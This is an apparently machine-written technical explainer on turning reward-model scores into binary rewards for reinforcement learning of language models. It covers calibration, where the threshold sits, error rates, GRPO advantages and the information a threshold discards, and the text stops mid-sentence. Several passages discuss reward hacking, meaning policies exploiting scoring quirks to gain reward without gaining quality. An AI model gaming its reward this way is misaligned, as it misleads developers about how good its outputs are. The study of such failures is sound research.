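# Thresholding reward-model scores into binary rewards: when it is justified and what it loses

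## Reward scores, thresholds and how training uses them

Developers use reinforcement learning to improve a language model after its initial training on text. The model, called the policy, writes several responses to a prompt. Each response receives a number, the reward, and an optimiser adjusts the policy to make high-reward responses more probable. For many tasks the reward comes from a reward model, a second trained network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a real-valued score. Some training pipelines replace this score with 1 if it lies above a threshold, often zero, and with 0 otherwise, and train the policy on these binary values.

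Thresholding reward-model scores combines two styles of training. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) separates preference fine-tuning, which relies on human judgements about style and other qualities that are hard to specify, from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which suits problems with checkable answers. Many tasks fall in between. For example, a maths problem has a right answer, but the developer may have no reference solution to check against. A reward model can still score the response, and a threshold converts that score into a binary reward. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) trains on thresholded reward-model scores and notes that this avoids the need for a verified answer to every training problem.

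### Two ways to train a reward model

A preference reward model learns from comparisons. Annotators read two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, links the scores to the probability that an annotator prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

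The prompt is $x$, the score is $r$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any real number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the network to make the formula assign high probability to the annotators' choices. The loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of that probability. A gap of 0.7 between two scores corresponds to a 67% chance that the annotator prefers the higher-scoring response, and a gap of 1.7 corresponds to an 85% chance.

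The formula uses only the gap between two scores. As Lambert notes, adding the same constant to every score leaves each predicted preference unchanged, so the position of zero is a convention. OpenAI's developers set it for InstructGPT, an early model trained on human preferences, by shifting the scores until the annotators' own demonstrations averaged zero, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). The comparisons behind such scores are also noisy. InstructGPT's annotators agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

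An outcome reward model learns from single responses, each with a label $c$ that is 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one. The network outputs a score $s$, the logistic function turns it into a probability of correctness $p = \sigma(s)$, and training minimises the cross-entropy

$$L = -\big[\,c \log p + (1-c)\log(1-p)\,\big]$$

This loss is small when the network puts high probability on the true label, and it grows without limit as the network becomes confident of the wrong one. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues built an early example in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) for GSM8K, their collection of 8,500 grade-school maths problems. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem from a language model, labelled each solution by its final answer alone, and trained a network to predict the label. A solution that reached the right answer through bad reasoning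 therefore counted as correct. Even so, the resulting score describes a response on its own, unlike a preference score, which is meaningful only relative to the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

A verifier is any procedure, rule-based or learned, that declares a response correct or incorrect. A rule-based verifier needs no training. A program compares the final answer with a reference answer, or runs the submitted code against a set of tests, and returns 1 or 0. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that a fixed rule also avoids a problem with learned reward models, which are accurate only for responses like those in their training data and so become less reliable as the policy changes and its responses drift away from that data. Rule-based verifiers also make errors. El Mansouri and colleagues mention exact-match checkers that reject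 a correct fraction because it is written in a different but equivalent form.

### Binarisation

A reward model becomes a learned verifier once a threshold $\tau$ cuts its score in two:

$$b(x,y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s(x,y) > \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This replacement is called binarisation. Setting $\tau = 0$ gives the sign threshold, which keeps only the sign of the score, so a response that scores 0.01 and one that scores 40 both earn 1. The sign threshold is the same for every prompt, but the formula also allows $\tau$ to vary by prompt, as it does in the theoretical analysis in *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

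A developer who wants a reward between 0 and 1 can use a soft reward instead of a threshold. A soft reward is a graded value, such as the probability $\sigma(s)$ that an outcome reward model assigns to correctness. Scores of 2.1, 0.4, −0.3 and −1.8 become soft rewards of 0.89, 0.60, 0.43 and 0.14, whereas the sign threshold turns them into 1, 1, 0 and 0.

### From reward to update

Policy-gradient methods, the usual family of training algorithms, adjust the log-probability of each sampled response in proportion to its advantage, which is the reward minus a baseline. Responses with a positive advantage become more likely, and those with a negative advantage become less likely. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the response leaves the expected update unchanged and makes the actual updates vary less from sample to sample.

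Earlier methods estimated the baseline with an additional network about as large as the policy. The Chinese company DeepSeek dispensed with that network in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The method samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt and uses the group's mean reward $\mu$ as the baseline. For response $i$ with reward $R_i$, the advantage is

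$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{d}, \qquad d = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}(R_j-\mu)^2}$$

where $d$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), a variant from Liu and colleagues, leaves out the division and uses $R_i - \mu$. (It also drops a division by response length, which has no bearing on thresholds.) Their objection to dividing by $d$ was that it gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong, because $d$ is small there.

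DeepSeek's researchers first used GRPO with graded scores from a trained reward model, sampling 64 responses to each question. They noted that comparing responses within a group suits reward models, which typically learn from comparisons between outputs for the same question. Developers of reasoning models have since applied GRPO mostly to binary rewards from rule-based verifiers. The formula accepts either kind of reward, but the resulting updates differ.

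Suppose a policy answers one maths problem four times, and a reward model scores the answers 2.1, 0.4, −0.3 and −1.8. The raw scores have a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1.40. If scores above zero become 1 and the rest become 0, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5.

| Raw score | Raw: Dr. GRPO advantage | Raw: GRPO advantage | Reward after the cut | Cut: Dr. GRPO advantage | Cut: GRPO advantage |
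|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | +2.0 | +1.43 | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |
| 0.4 | +0.3 | +0.21 | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |
| −0.3 | −0.4 | −0.29 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| −1.8 | −1.9 | −1.36 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |

The exact GRPO values depend on the formula used for the standard deviation, as *OR Else* (2026) also mentions. Dividing the squared deviations by $G-1$ instead of $G$ would shrink the values in the last column to ±0.87.

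Raw and thresholded rewards favour the same two answers in this group only because the mean score is close to zero. Adding 0.5 to all four scores would leave the raw advantages unchanged but push the third answer over the threshold, so it would be rewarded too.

The bigger change is in how the answers share the positive advantage. With raw scores, the top answer gets 2.0 of the 2.3 units under Dr. GRPO, or 87%. After thresholding, the top two answers share it equally. The threshold also keeps only the narrowest gap in the group, the 0.7 between 0.4 and −0.3, and widens it from 0.5 to 2 in GRPO's units. It removes the gap of 1.7 between the top two answers and the gap of 1.5 between the bottom two. If the top two answers are correct and the others are not, the removed differences had nothing to do with correctness. If the answer with score 0.4 is wrong, the threshold rewards it as much as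 the best answer, whereas the raw score would have rewarded it only slightly.

Groups whose answers all fall on the same side of the threshold behave differently again. Their rewards are identical, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, worked out the general case for binary rewards. If $k$ of $G$ responses earn 1, GRPO moves the policy away from the average 0-response and towards the average 1-response, with a multiplier of

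$$d = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

For a group of four answers, the multiplier is 0.5 when their binary rewards split evenly, 0.43 when they split three to one, and zero when they are all the same.

Raw scores rarely tie, so a group almost always produces an update, even when its answers don't differ in any way that matters. GRPO's division by the standard deviation can turn tiny score differences into large advantages. For example, if four equally wrong answers score −1.79, −1.80, −1.80 and −1.81, Dr. GRPO gives the highest and lowest advantages of +0.01 and −0.01, while GRPO gives them +1.41 and −1.41, about as much as the best and worst answers get in the table.

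### Wrong verdicts and reward hacking

Once the reward is a yes or a no, it can be wrong in a way that a graded score cannot. A false positive is an incorrect response that receives reward 1, and a false negative is a correct response that receives reward 0. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of incorrect responses that receive 1; the false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of correct responses that receive 0. The Youden index combines them:

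$$J = 1 - \text{FPR} - \text{FNR}$$

$J$ is the probability that a correct response earns 1 minus the probability that an incorrect response does. A perfect verifier has $J = 1$. At $J = 0$ the reward is uninformative, because correct and incorrect responses earn 1 equally often. In the analysis by El Mansouri and colleagues, random labelling errors shrink a Dr. GRPO update by the factor $J$.

$J$ belongs to a score and a threshold together. Suppose that, of the four answers above, those with scores 2.1 and −0.3 are correct and the other two are wrong. The cut at zero rewards one correct and one incorrect answer, so both error rates are one half and $J$ is zero. Yet the scores do contain information about correctness: pair each correct answer with each incorrect one, and the correct answer scores higher in three pairs out of four. Viswanathan and colleagues call this kind of share, the probability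 that the better of two unequal responses scores higher, discriminative ability. A cut at 1 would have recovered some of the information, with no false positives, one false negative and $J = 0.5$. (Four answers are of course far too few to estimate an error rate.)

Errors matter more in training than in a one-off evaluation, because the policy changes in response to them. Reward hacking is a gain in measured reward without a gain in the quality the reward is meant to measure. Lambert treats the risk as inherent in learning from human feedback, where the reward is at best a proxy for what developers want. Cobbe and colleagues found a milder, related problem without training the policy on the score. They sampled many solutions to each test problem and kept the one their network scored highest. Accuracy improved up to about 400 solutions per problem and then began to fall, which they attributed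 to wrong solutions that the network scored highly. Reinforcement learning can make the problem worse, because each update makes high-scoring responses more common in the next round of samples.

When the reward is a graded score, training reinforces any feature that raises the score, relevant or not. Viswanathan and colleagues found that many popular reward models assign different scores to equally good responses, a tendency they call oversensitivity. They argue that score differences between better and worse responses help training, but that differences among equally good ones harm it because a policy can learn to exploit them. A developer who sees scores of 2.1, 0.4, −0.3 and −1.8 cannot tell from the numbers alone which gaps reflect quality. The 1.7 gap between the top two answers might separate a sound solution from a lucky guess, or it might come from formatting. The 0.7 gap that crosses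 zero might separate right from wrong, or it might be noise. Training on raw scores uses all of these gaps, while training on their signs uses only the one that crosses zero.

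## Theory: what zero means and where to put the threshold

A sign threshold uses zero as the cutoff between responses that deserve a reward and those that do not. Zero has a definite meaning for an outcome reward model, but it has no meaning for a preference reward model until the developer defines it.

### Zero in an outcome reward model

An outcome reward model converts its score into an estimated probability of correctness, $p = \sigma(s)$. Since $\sigma(0) = 0.5$, a positive score means an estimated probability above one half. Raising the threshold to 2.2 raises the required probability to about 90%.

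The translation is only as good as the probabilities. Statisticians call a probability calibrated if it matches the real frequency, so that 70% of the responses with $p = 0.7$ are correct. Cross-entropy training pushes the network towards calibration. Take a set of responses that the network cannot tell apart, and suppose that a share $q$ of them are correct. The average loss on the set is

$$-\big[\,q \log p + (1-q)\log(1-p)\,\big]$$

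which reaches its minimum at $p = q$. The network therefore does best by outputting the true share. The ideal score is then the logit of that share, $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$, as Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) note in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*. With calibrated probabilities, the sign threshold is the ordinary rule of choosing the more probable class, which the survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) describes as fully justified when both kinds of error matter equally.

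Calibration belongs to a network together with a set of responses, however. Cobbe and colleagues trained theirs on 100 solutions per problem from one language model, and another model may be right more often. The survey gives a correction for this case. If the ratio of correct to incorrect responses was $r$ in the training data and is $r'$ in use, the threshold on the probability should be $r/(r+r')$. Suppose a developer balances the training data, so that $r = 1$, and then scores a policy that is right one time in ten, so that $r' = 1/9$. The threshold should be 0.9, which corresponds to a score of 2.2 instead of zero. (The correction assumes that only the proportions change, and that correct and incorrect responses each look as they did before.)

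### Zero in a preference reward model

Comparisons between responses leave the zero open. The earlier point about adding a constant to every score also holds for a different constant on each prompt. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, write the equivalent models as

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + C(x)$$

where $C$ can be any function of the prompt. Both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so $C(x)$ cancels when the model subtracts one score from the other. The predicted preferences do not change, and neither does the training loss. A model that scores the answers to some question between 3 and 5 fits the data exactly as well as one that scores them between −12 and −10. The starting weights and the details of the optimisation settle the level, and nothing ties it to quality.

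*Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan et al.) includes a question about Wimbledon for which Skywork V1, a publicly available preference reward model, gives negative scores to both right and wrong answers. The sign threshold would give all of these answers a reward of zero. A group made up of such answers would produce no update, even if the raw scores ranked them perfectly.

Training on the raw scores avoids this problem because subtracting the group's mean removes $C(x)$. If the scores are thresholded first, $C(x)$ still affects the reward. Wang and colleagues make this point about non-linear transformations in general. They also warn against passing a preference score through the logistic function as though it came from an outcome reward model, because only differences between preference scores can be read as log-odds. A soft reward of $\sigma(s)$ is therefore as arbitrary as the sign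 threshold when $s$ is a preference score.

The usual test of whether a preference reward model is calibrated concerns choices among responses. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) takes reward models from the benchmark RewardBench 2, converts their scores for four candidate responses into a probability that each is the best, and checks these probabilities against the benchmark's answers. The best-calibrated models also tended to be accurate. But these probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so a model could be perfectly calibrated on this test wherever its zero lies.

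For decisions about single responses, such as whether to block one on safety grounds, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) calls for an additional calibration layer that converts scores into probabilities. A simple version fits $p = \sigma(as + b)$ to responses with known labels and places the threshold at $s = -b/a$. This corrects a shift that all prompts share, but not a $C(x)$ that varies from prompt to prompt, because $b$ is the same for every prompt.

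### What a shift does to the error rates

A small example shows how many answers a misplaced zero can mislabel. Suppose the scores of correct and incorrect answers are normally distributed with means 1 and −1, respectively, and that both distributions have standard deviation 1. With the threshold at zero, 15.9% of incorrect answers pass, because their scores are more than one standard deviation above their mean. By symmetry, 15.9% of correct answers fail. Now suppose every score shifts up or down by 1.5.

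| Change to every score | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | $J$ at threshold zero | Correct answer outscores incorrect one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.9% | 15.9% | 0.68 | 92% |
| +1.5 | 69% | 0.6% | 0.30 | 92% |
| −1.5 | 0.6% | 69% | 0.30 | 92% |

The last column shows what accuracy tests for preference reward models usually measure, and it does not change. A developer could therefore pick the model with the best ranking accuracy and still get a poor verifier by using the signs of its scores as labels.

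If the shift were the same for every prompt, the developer could move the threshold by 1.5 and recover the original $J$, but a shift that varies across prompts is harder to undo. Suppose scores rise by 1.5 on half the prompts and fall by 1.5 on the other half. The average score over all prompts stays the same, so checking it would not detect the shift. Both error rates at zero are then 35%, and $J$ is 0.30. The best single threshold for all prompts raises $J$ only to about 0.35. To recover 0.68, the developer needs a separate threshold for each kind of prompt.

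Errors of scale are harmless by comparison. Multiplying every score by a positive number doesn't change the sign of any score, so zero can still be the right threshold for an overconfident outcome reward model.

### Which threshold is best?

A developer with some labelled responses can measure which threshold works best for a given goal. Three common goals lead to different thresholds.

One goal is to mislabel as few responses as possible. If a share $\pi$ of the policy's responses are correct, the overall error rate is

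$$\pi \cdot \text{FNR} + (1-\pi)\cdot\text{FPR}$$

and the best threshold lies at the score where a response is equally likely to be correct or incorrect. In the unshifted example, Bayes' rule gives the log-odds of correctness at score $s$ as $2s + \log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$. Setting this to zero yields

$$\tau = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

| Share of responses correct | Threshold with fewest errors | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Overall error rate | $J$ |
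|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.10 | 1.8% | 54% | 7.0% | 0.44 |
| 50% | 0 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% | 0.68 |
| 90% | −1.10 | 54% | 1.8% | 7.0% | 0.44 |

When correct answers are rare, most answers that score near zero are wrong ones that happened to score high, so a strict threshold is better, even though it gives no reward to more than half of the correct answers. A more lenient threshold is better when correct answers are common.

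Reinforcement learning is supposed to raise $\pi$, so this threshold falls as training succeeds. For a policy that improves from 10% to 90% correct, it would need to move from 1.10 to −1.10. A threshold left at 1.10 would mislabel 49% of all responses by the end, nearly all of them correct answers that receive 0. The threshold also needs to differ between prompts at any given point in training, because the policy's success rate varies with their difficulty.

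Classifiers outside language modelling face this problem too. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) reports that calibration error generally grows as the class proportions in use move away from those in development. Temperature scaling, which divides all scores by one fitted constant, was not enough to repair it. This is because a change in $\pi$ adds a constant to the log-odds, as in the formula above, and rescaling cannot move the point where the score crosses zero.

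A developer can instead choose the threshold that maximizes $J$. This threshold does not depend on the proportion of correct responses, because the false-positive rate is calculated only over incorrect responses and the false-negative rate only over correct ones. $J$ is highest where the two score distributions have equal density, which in the unshifted example is at zero for any $\pi$. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025), a paper on language models as judges, recommends maximizing $J$ and tuning the threshold on labelled data separate from the final evaluation data. Maximizing $J$ also suits training on binary rewards, because El Mansouri and colleagues showed that random labelling errors shrink a Dr. GRPO update by the factor $J$.

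Most rewarded responses can be wrong even when $J$ is high. If 10% of responses are correct, only 37% of those scoring above zero are correct, compared with 74% of those scoring above 1.10. The threshold that maximizes $J$ also moves if the responses themselves change. Suppose training leads the policy to write wrong answers that the reward model scores higher, raising their mean score from −1 to 0. Half of them then score above zero, $J$ at that threshold falls to 0.34, and the best threshold moves to 0.5.

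The two errors may also differ in how much harm they do. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, sets out the general rule, which is to choose the class with the lowest expected cost. Applied to rewards, giving 1 to a response that is correct with probability $p$ has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,c_{FP}$, where $c_{FP}$ is the cost of a false positive. Giving it 0 has an expected cost of $p\,c_{FN}$, where $c_{FN}$ is the cost of a false negative. The response should earn 1 when

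$$p > \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP}+c_{FN}}$$

If rewarding a wrong answer does four times as much harm as failing to reward a right one, the bar is a probability of 0.8, or a score of 1.39 from a calibrated outcome reward model. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) combines costs and class proportions in a single threshold. In the unshifted example the combination is

$$\tau = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\log\frac{1-\pi}{\pi} + \log\frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FN}}\right]$$

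The formula also shows that maximising $J$ implicitly assumes a cost ratio that changes with $\pi$, since the threshold would not otherwise stay at zero. When 10% of responses are correct, maximising $J$ treats a false negative as nine times as costly as a false positive, and at 90% correct the ratio is reversed. *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* makes this criticism of the use of $J$ in medical testing and recommends that researchers state their costs explicitly. Costs are harder to state for a training reward than for a diagnosis, because the cost of an error depends on what the policy later learns from it.

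### Does a binary truth call for a binary reward?

In many tasks an answer is either right or wrong, but the developer doesn't know which. The simplest argument for thresholding, that the reward should be either 1 or 0 because the answer is either right or wrong, therefore doesn't hold.

Take a response with a calibrated probability of 0.6. The ideal reward is 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.4. A soft reward of 0.6 misses the ideal by 0.4 in the first case and by 0.6 in the second, so its mean squared error is

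$$0.6 \times 0.4^2 + 0.4 \times 0.6^2 = 0.24$$

Thresholding gives the response a reward of 1, which is right 60% of the time and off by 1 otherwise, so the mean squared error is 0.40. In general, for a probability $p$, the soft reward has an error of $p(1-p)$ and the hard reward has an error of $p$ or $1-p$, whichever is smaller. The hard reward's error is larger unless $p$ is 0 or 1, where the two are equal.

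This is a known property of squared error, which is called a proper scoring rule because its expected value is lowest when the stated number equals the true probability. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes RLCR, a training method that relies on this property. RLCR has the policy state its confidence with each answer and subtracts the squared error of that confidence from the reward. The truth is binary there too, and the best confidence to state is usually between 0 and 1.

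A developer needs a further reason to threshold the score, and poor calibration might be one. Suppose the model outputs 0.6 for responses that are correct a share $q$ of the time. The soft reward then has a mean squared error of $q(1-q) + (0.6-q)^2$, while the hard reward, which rounds 0.6 up to 1, has an error of $1-q$. The hard reward has the lower error only when $q$ exceeds 0.8, which means the model must be badly underconfident for rounding up to help.

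Underconfidence of that size can occur at higher scores. If half of the answers in the unshifted Gaussian example are correct, the true probability of correctness at a score of 1 is $\sigma(2) = 0.88$, but treating the score as a logit gives $\sigma(1) = 0.73$. At that score the hard reward has a slightly lower error than the uncorrected soft reward, 0.119 against 0.127. A corrected soft reward of 0.88 would lower the error to 0.105, and the labelled responses needed to find a good threshold would also be enough to make the correction. Miscalibration therefore favours a threshold mainly when the developer lacks such labels but has reason to trust zero as the threshold, or when the correction would soon become inaccurate because the policy keeps changing.

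Thresholding might also help by limiting exploitation. Squared error on a fixed set of responses measures how accurately a reward scores those responses, but a policy in training can learn to raise a graded reward in ways unrelated to correctness. Knowing whether the truth is binary does not settle whether a threshold prevents enough of this exploitation to make up for its larger error.

### Giving zero a meaning

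The soft-reward argument requires a probability of correctness, which a preference reward model does not provide. Several methods give a reward score of zero a meaning, but that meaning differs between methods.

Wang and colleagues define a good response as one that an annotator would prefer to a chosen reference response. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of that is

$$P(\text{good} \mid x,y) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r_{\text{ref}}(x)\big)$$

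where $r_{\text{ref}}(x)$ is the reference's score. Any $C(x)$ appears in both terms and cancels. A centred score of zero now means an even chance of beating the reference.

Their method then uses the logarithm of this probability as the reward, and they call the result the log-sigmoid-centred transformation. Developers often penalise a policy for moving away from its starting point $\pi_0$, and with a penalty of weight $\gamma$, the best policy for a reward $u$ is proportional to $\pi_0 \exp(u/\gamma)$. They want this policy to be the starting policy reweighted by each response's probability of being good, raised to the power $1/\gamma$, so $u$ must be the logarithm of that probability.

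The transformed reward rises almost linearly while a response is well below the reference and flattens out above it. Wang and colleagues compare two responses that beat the reference with probabilities 0.99 and 0.999. With $\gamma = 1$, training on raw scores would multiply the ratio of the second response's probability to the first's by about ten, while training on the transformed reward would change it by about 1%. Like a threshold, the transformation gives responses well above the reference nearly the same reward, but it still distinguishes between poor responses, which a threshold would score alike.

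A developer who wants a binary reward can use the same reference as a per-prompt threshold and give 1 to any response that scores above it. How well this works depends on the reference. For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used variations of "I can't answer that", which are known to be acceptable. For helpfulness, they sampled 64 responses per prompt from the policy before reinforcement learning and set the reference at the 85th percentile of their scores.

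A percentile makes sense as a standard for helpfulness, where the goal is to do better than before, but it is a poor standard for correctness. On every prompt, about 15% of the starting policy's responses would earn 1, regardless of how many are correct. If 90% are correct, at least five-sixths of the correct responses would earn 0. If none are correct, every 1 would be a false positive.

Setting the threshold at the score of a known correct solution is better but still rejects many correct answers. In the Gaussian example, a second correct answer outscores the known one only half the time, so the false-negative rate is 50%. Incorrect answers outscore the known one 8% of the time, so $J$ is 0.42. A threshold halfway between the scores of one correct and one incorrect answer does better, with both error rates at 21% and $J$ at 0.59.

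Eisenstein and colleagues build a similar midpoint into the training of the reward model. They add a penalty to the loss for each pair of a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$:

$$\eta\,\big(r(x,y^+) + r(x,y^-)\big)^2$$

where $\eta$ is a small positive number. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the difference between the two scores and the penalty only on their sum, so for a single pair the model can satisfy both by placing the scores at equal distances on either side of zero. The researchers wanted to combine several reward models by taking the median or minimum of their scores, which is meaningless if each model has its own $C(x)$. They point out that reward models trained on labels for single responses do not need the penalty.

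How useful this zero is as a threshold depends on which answers annotators compared. Zero falls between right and wrong if they compared a correct answer with an incorrect one. But if both answers were correct and one was merely clearer, zero falls between two correct answers, and the sign threshold will reject many responses for their style. The network also has to generalise the right level from its training prompts to new ones.

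A looser constraint gives less protection. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* proposes a penalty that pushes the sum of the scores in each training batch towards zero, to make reward models more robust to over-optimisation. A batch covers many prompts, so the scores for some prompts can be well above zero and those for others well below it while the sum stays at zero. The example with half the prompts raised by 1.5 and half lowered by 1.5 satisfies this constraint and still has a $J$ of 0.30.

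More informative labels address the cause directly. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, argue that relative scores make it hard to set a trustworthy acceptance threshold. Their reward model outputs a probability for each rating from 1 to 9. It learns which part of the scale to use from labels of good, normal or bad on some of the training responses, and the rest of the data can be ordinary comparisons. Across four model sizes, these labels changed the average benchmark score by between −0.3 and +0.7 points. Such benchmarks mostly measure ranking, so they are a weak test of whether a fixed cut on the scale separates acceptable from unacceptable responses. A developer interested in correctness would also need correctness labels, since a maths answer labelled "good" might only be well written.

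Without labels, a developer can compute a threshold for each prompt from the scores, for instance the mean or median of the group that GRPO samples. This removes $C(x)$, because the threshold moves with the scores, but it also makes it impossible to recognise a group in which every answer is wrong. With four different scores, a median threshold gives 1 to the top two answers whether all four are correct or none are. Any formula that uses only score differences within the prompt has this problem, since four bad answers and four good ones can have exactly the same differences.

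## Theory: what a threshold discards and which incentives it removes

Even a well-placed threshold discards most of the information in a reward-model score. Some of the lost differences between scores reflect real differences in quality, which training could have used. Others are scoring errors that a policy could have learned to exploit.

### What is lost from each response

After binarisation, a response carries at most one bit of information, the amount in a fair coin toss. It carries a full bit only if half of all responses pass. If a share $p$ passes, the average is

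$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Thresholding discards all ordering within each class. Raw scores rank all 28 pairs among eight responses with different scores. If $k$ of the eight pass, the binary reward ranks only the $k(8-k)$ pairs that contain one pass and one fail, which is 16 pairs for an even split and seven if a single response passes. *Rewards as Labels* (Zhai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats binary rewards as labels that sort a group of responses into two sets, and trains the policy as a classifier that separates the sets. Responses in the same set can still get different weights, but the weights depend on how far the policy has already moved towards or away from each response, not on the response's quality.

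Statisticians measure the loss from splitting a continuous variable in two by its effect on correlations. Suppose the scores follow a normal distribution, rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a share $p$ lies above the threshold $z$. The covariance between the score and its binary label is $\varphi(z)$, the height of the standard normal curve at the threshold, and the label's variance is $p(1-p)$. The squared correlation between score and label is therefore

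$$\rho^2 = \frac{\varphi(z)^2}{p(1-p)}$$

| Share of responses that pass | Bits per response | Squared correlation with the score | Samples needed, relative to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.64 | 1.6 times |
| 25% | 0.81 | 0.54 | 1.9 times |
| 10% | 0.47 | 0.34 | 2.9 times |
| 5% | 0.29 | 0.22 | 4.5 times |
| 1% | 0.08 | 0.07 | 14 times |

Cohen (1983), in *The Cost of Dichotomization*, used this formula to show what psychology researchers lose when they split a variable into high and low. If another quantity is jointly normal with the score, the label explains only $\rho^2$ times as much of that quantity's variance as the score does. Splitting at the mean weakens a statistical test about as much as discarding 38% of the cases, and splitting one standard deviation away weakens it about as much as discarding 55%. Policy-gradient training also estimates a direction from noisy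 samples, so the last column of the table roughly indicates how many more responses it needs with binary rewards to get an equally clear signal.

Splitting a crude measurement adds its own error to the measurement error already there, so Cohen called it a misconception that crudeness justifies the split. The same argument applies to the defence that reward-model scores are too noisy to deserve a fine scale. MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues (2002) later reviewed psychologists' justifications for the practice and found it rarely defensible. *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, a medical statistics article, adds that there is usually no reason to suppose that a real divide exists, or that it would lie at the median if it did. This doubt also applies to a reward that gives 1 to the top half of each group.

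The numbers in the table are based on the assumption that quality rises steadily with the score, as helpfulness or clarity might, so they don't apply directly to answers that are simply right or wrong.

### Groups that give no signal

As noted earlier, groups whose responses all pass or all fail produce no update. If each of $G$ responses passes independently with probability $p$, all of them pass with probability $p^G$ and all of them fail with probability $(1-p)^G$. The share of groups that produce an update is

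$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

| Probability that a response passes | Groups of 8 | Groups of 16 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 57% | 81% | 99.9% |
| 5% | 34% | 56% | 96% |
| 1% | 8% | 15% | 47% |

At a pass rate of 1%, a developer who uses groups of eight has to sample about 100 responses for each group that provides a learning signal. The formula is symmetric, so groups for prompts with a pass rate of 99% provide a signal just as rarely, although the policy has little left to learn from those prompts.

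The relevant $p$ is the pass rate on a single prompt, not the average over prompts. If the policy always passes on half of the prompts and always fails on the other half, the average is 50% but no group gives a signal. A misplaced zero can have much the same effect. In the earlier example with normally distributed scores, suppose half of the answers are correct and every score on a prompt is 4 points too high. Nearly all answers then pass, and only about 0.5% of groups of eight produce an update.

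Raw scores still produce updates when every answer fails, but these updates help only if a higher score means an answer is closer to being right. That is plausible in object localisation, where a predicted box can miss its target by a little or by a lot. In a maths problem, one wrong answer may outscore another because most of its argument is sound, or only because it looks more polished.

### The best policy under a binary reward

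The losses so far concern single responses and groups. To see where training leads in the long run, it helps to work out which policy a given reward favours. The penalty for moving away from the starting policy $\pi_0$, mentioned earlier, is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

which is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they separate. The prompt is fixed here and left out of the notation. Training then maximises the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty (written $\gamma$ earlier).

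The earlier formula for the best policy follows from a short calculation, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out. Differentiating with respect to the probability of one response, with a multiplier $\lambda$ that keeps the probabilities summing to one, gives

$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

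and therefore

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

*Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) applies the result to a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Every passing response then has its weight multiplied by $e^{1/\beta}$, while the weight of every failing response stays the same. If the starting policy passes with probability $p_0$, the best policy's pass rate $p^*$ satisfies

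$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}$$

With $\beta = 0.5$, the odds of passing grow by a factor of 7.4, so a pass rate of 20% becomes 65%. At a fixed $\beta$, this factor depends only on the gap between the two reward values. The general formula for two-valued rewards in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) implies that changing the failure reward from 0 to −1 would square the factor and raise the same 20% pass rate to 93%.

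Two passing responses have their weights multiplied by the same number, so their relative frequency does not change. If a policy initially writes three accepted proofs by induction for each accepted proof by contradiction, the best policy keeps that ratio. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the reason visible by splitting the penalty into three parts:

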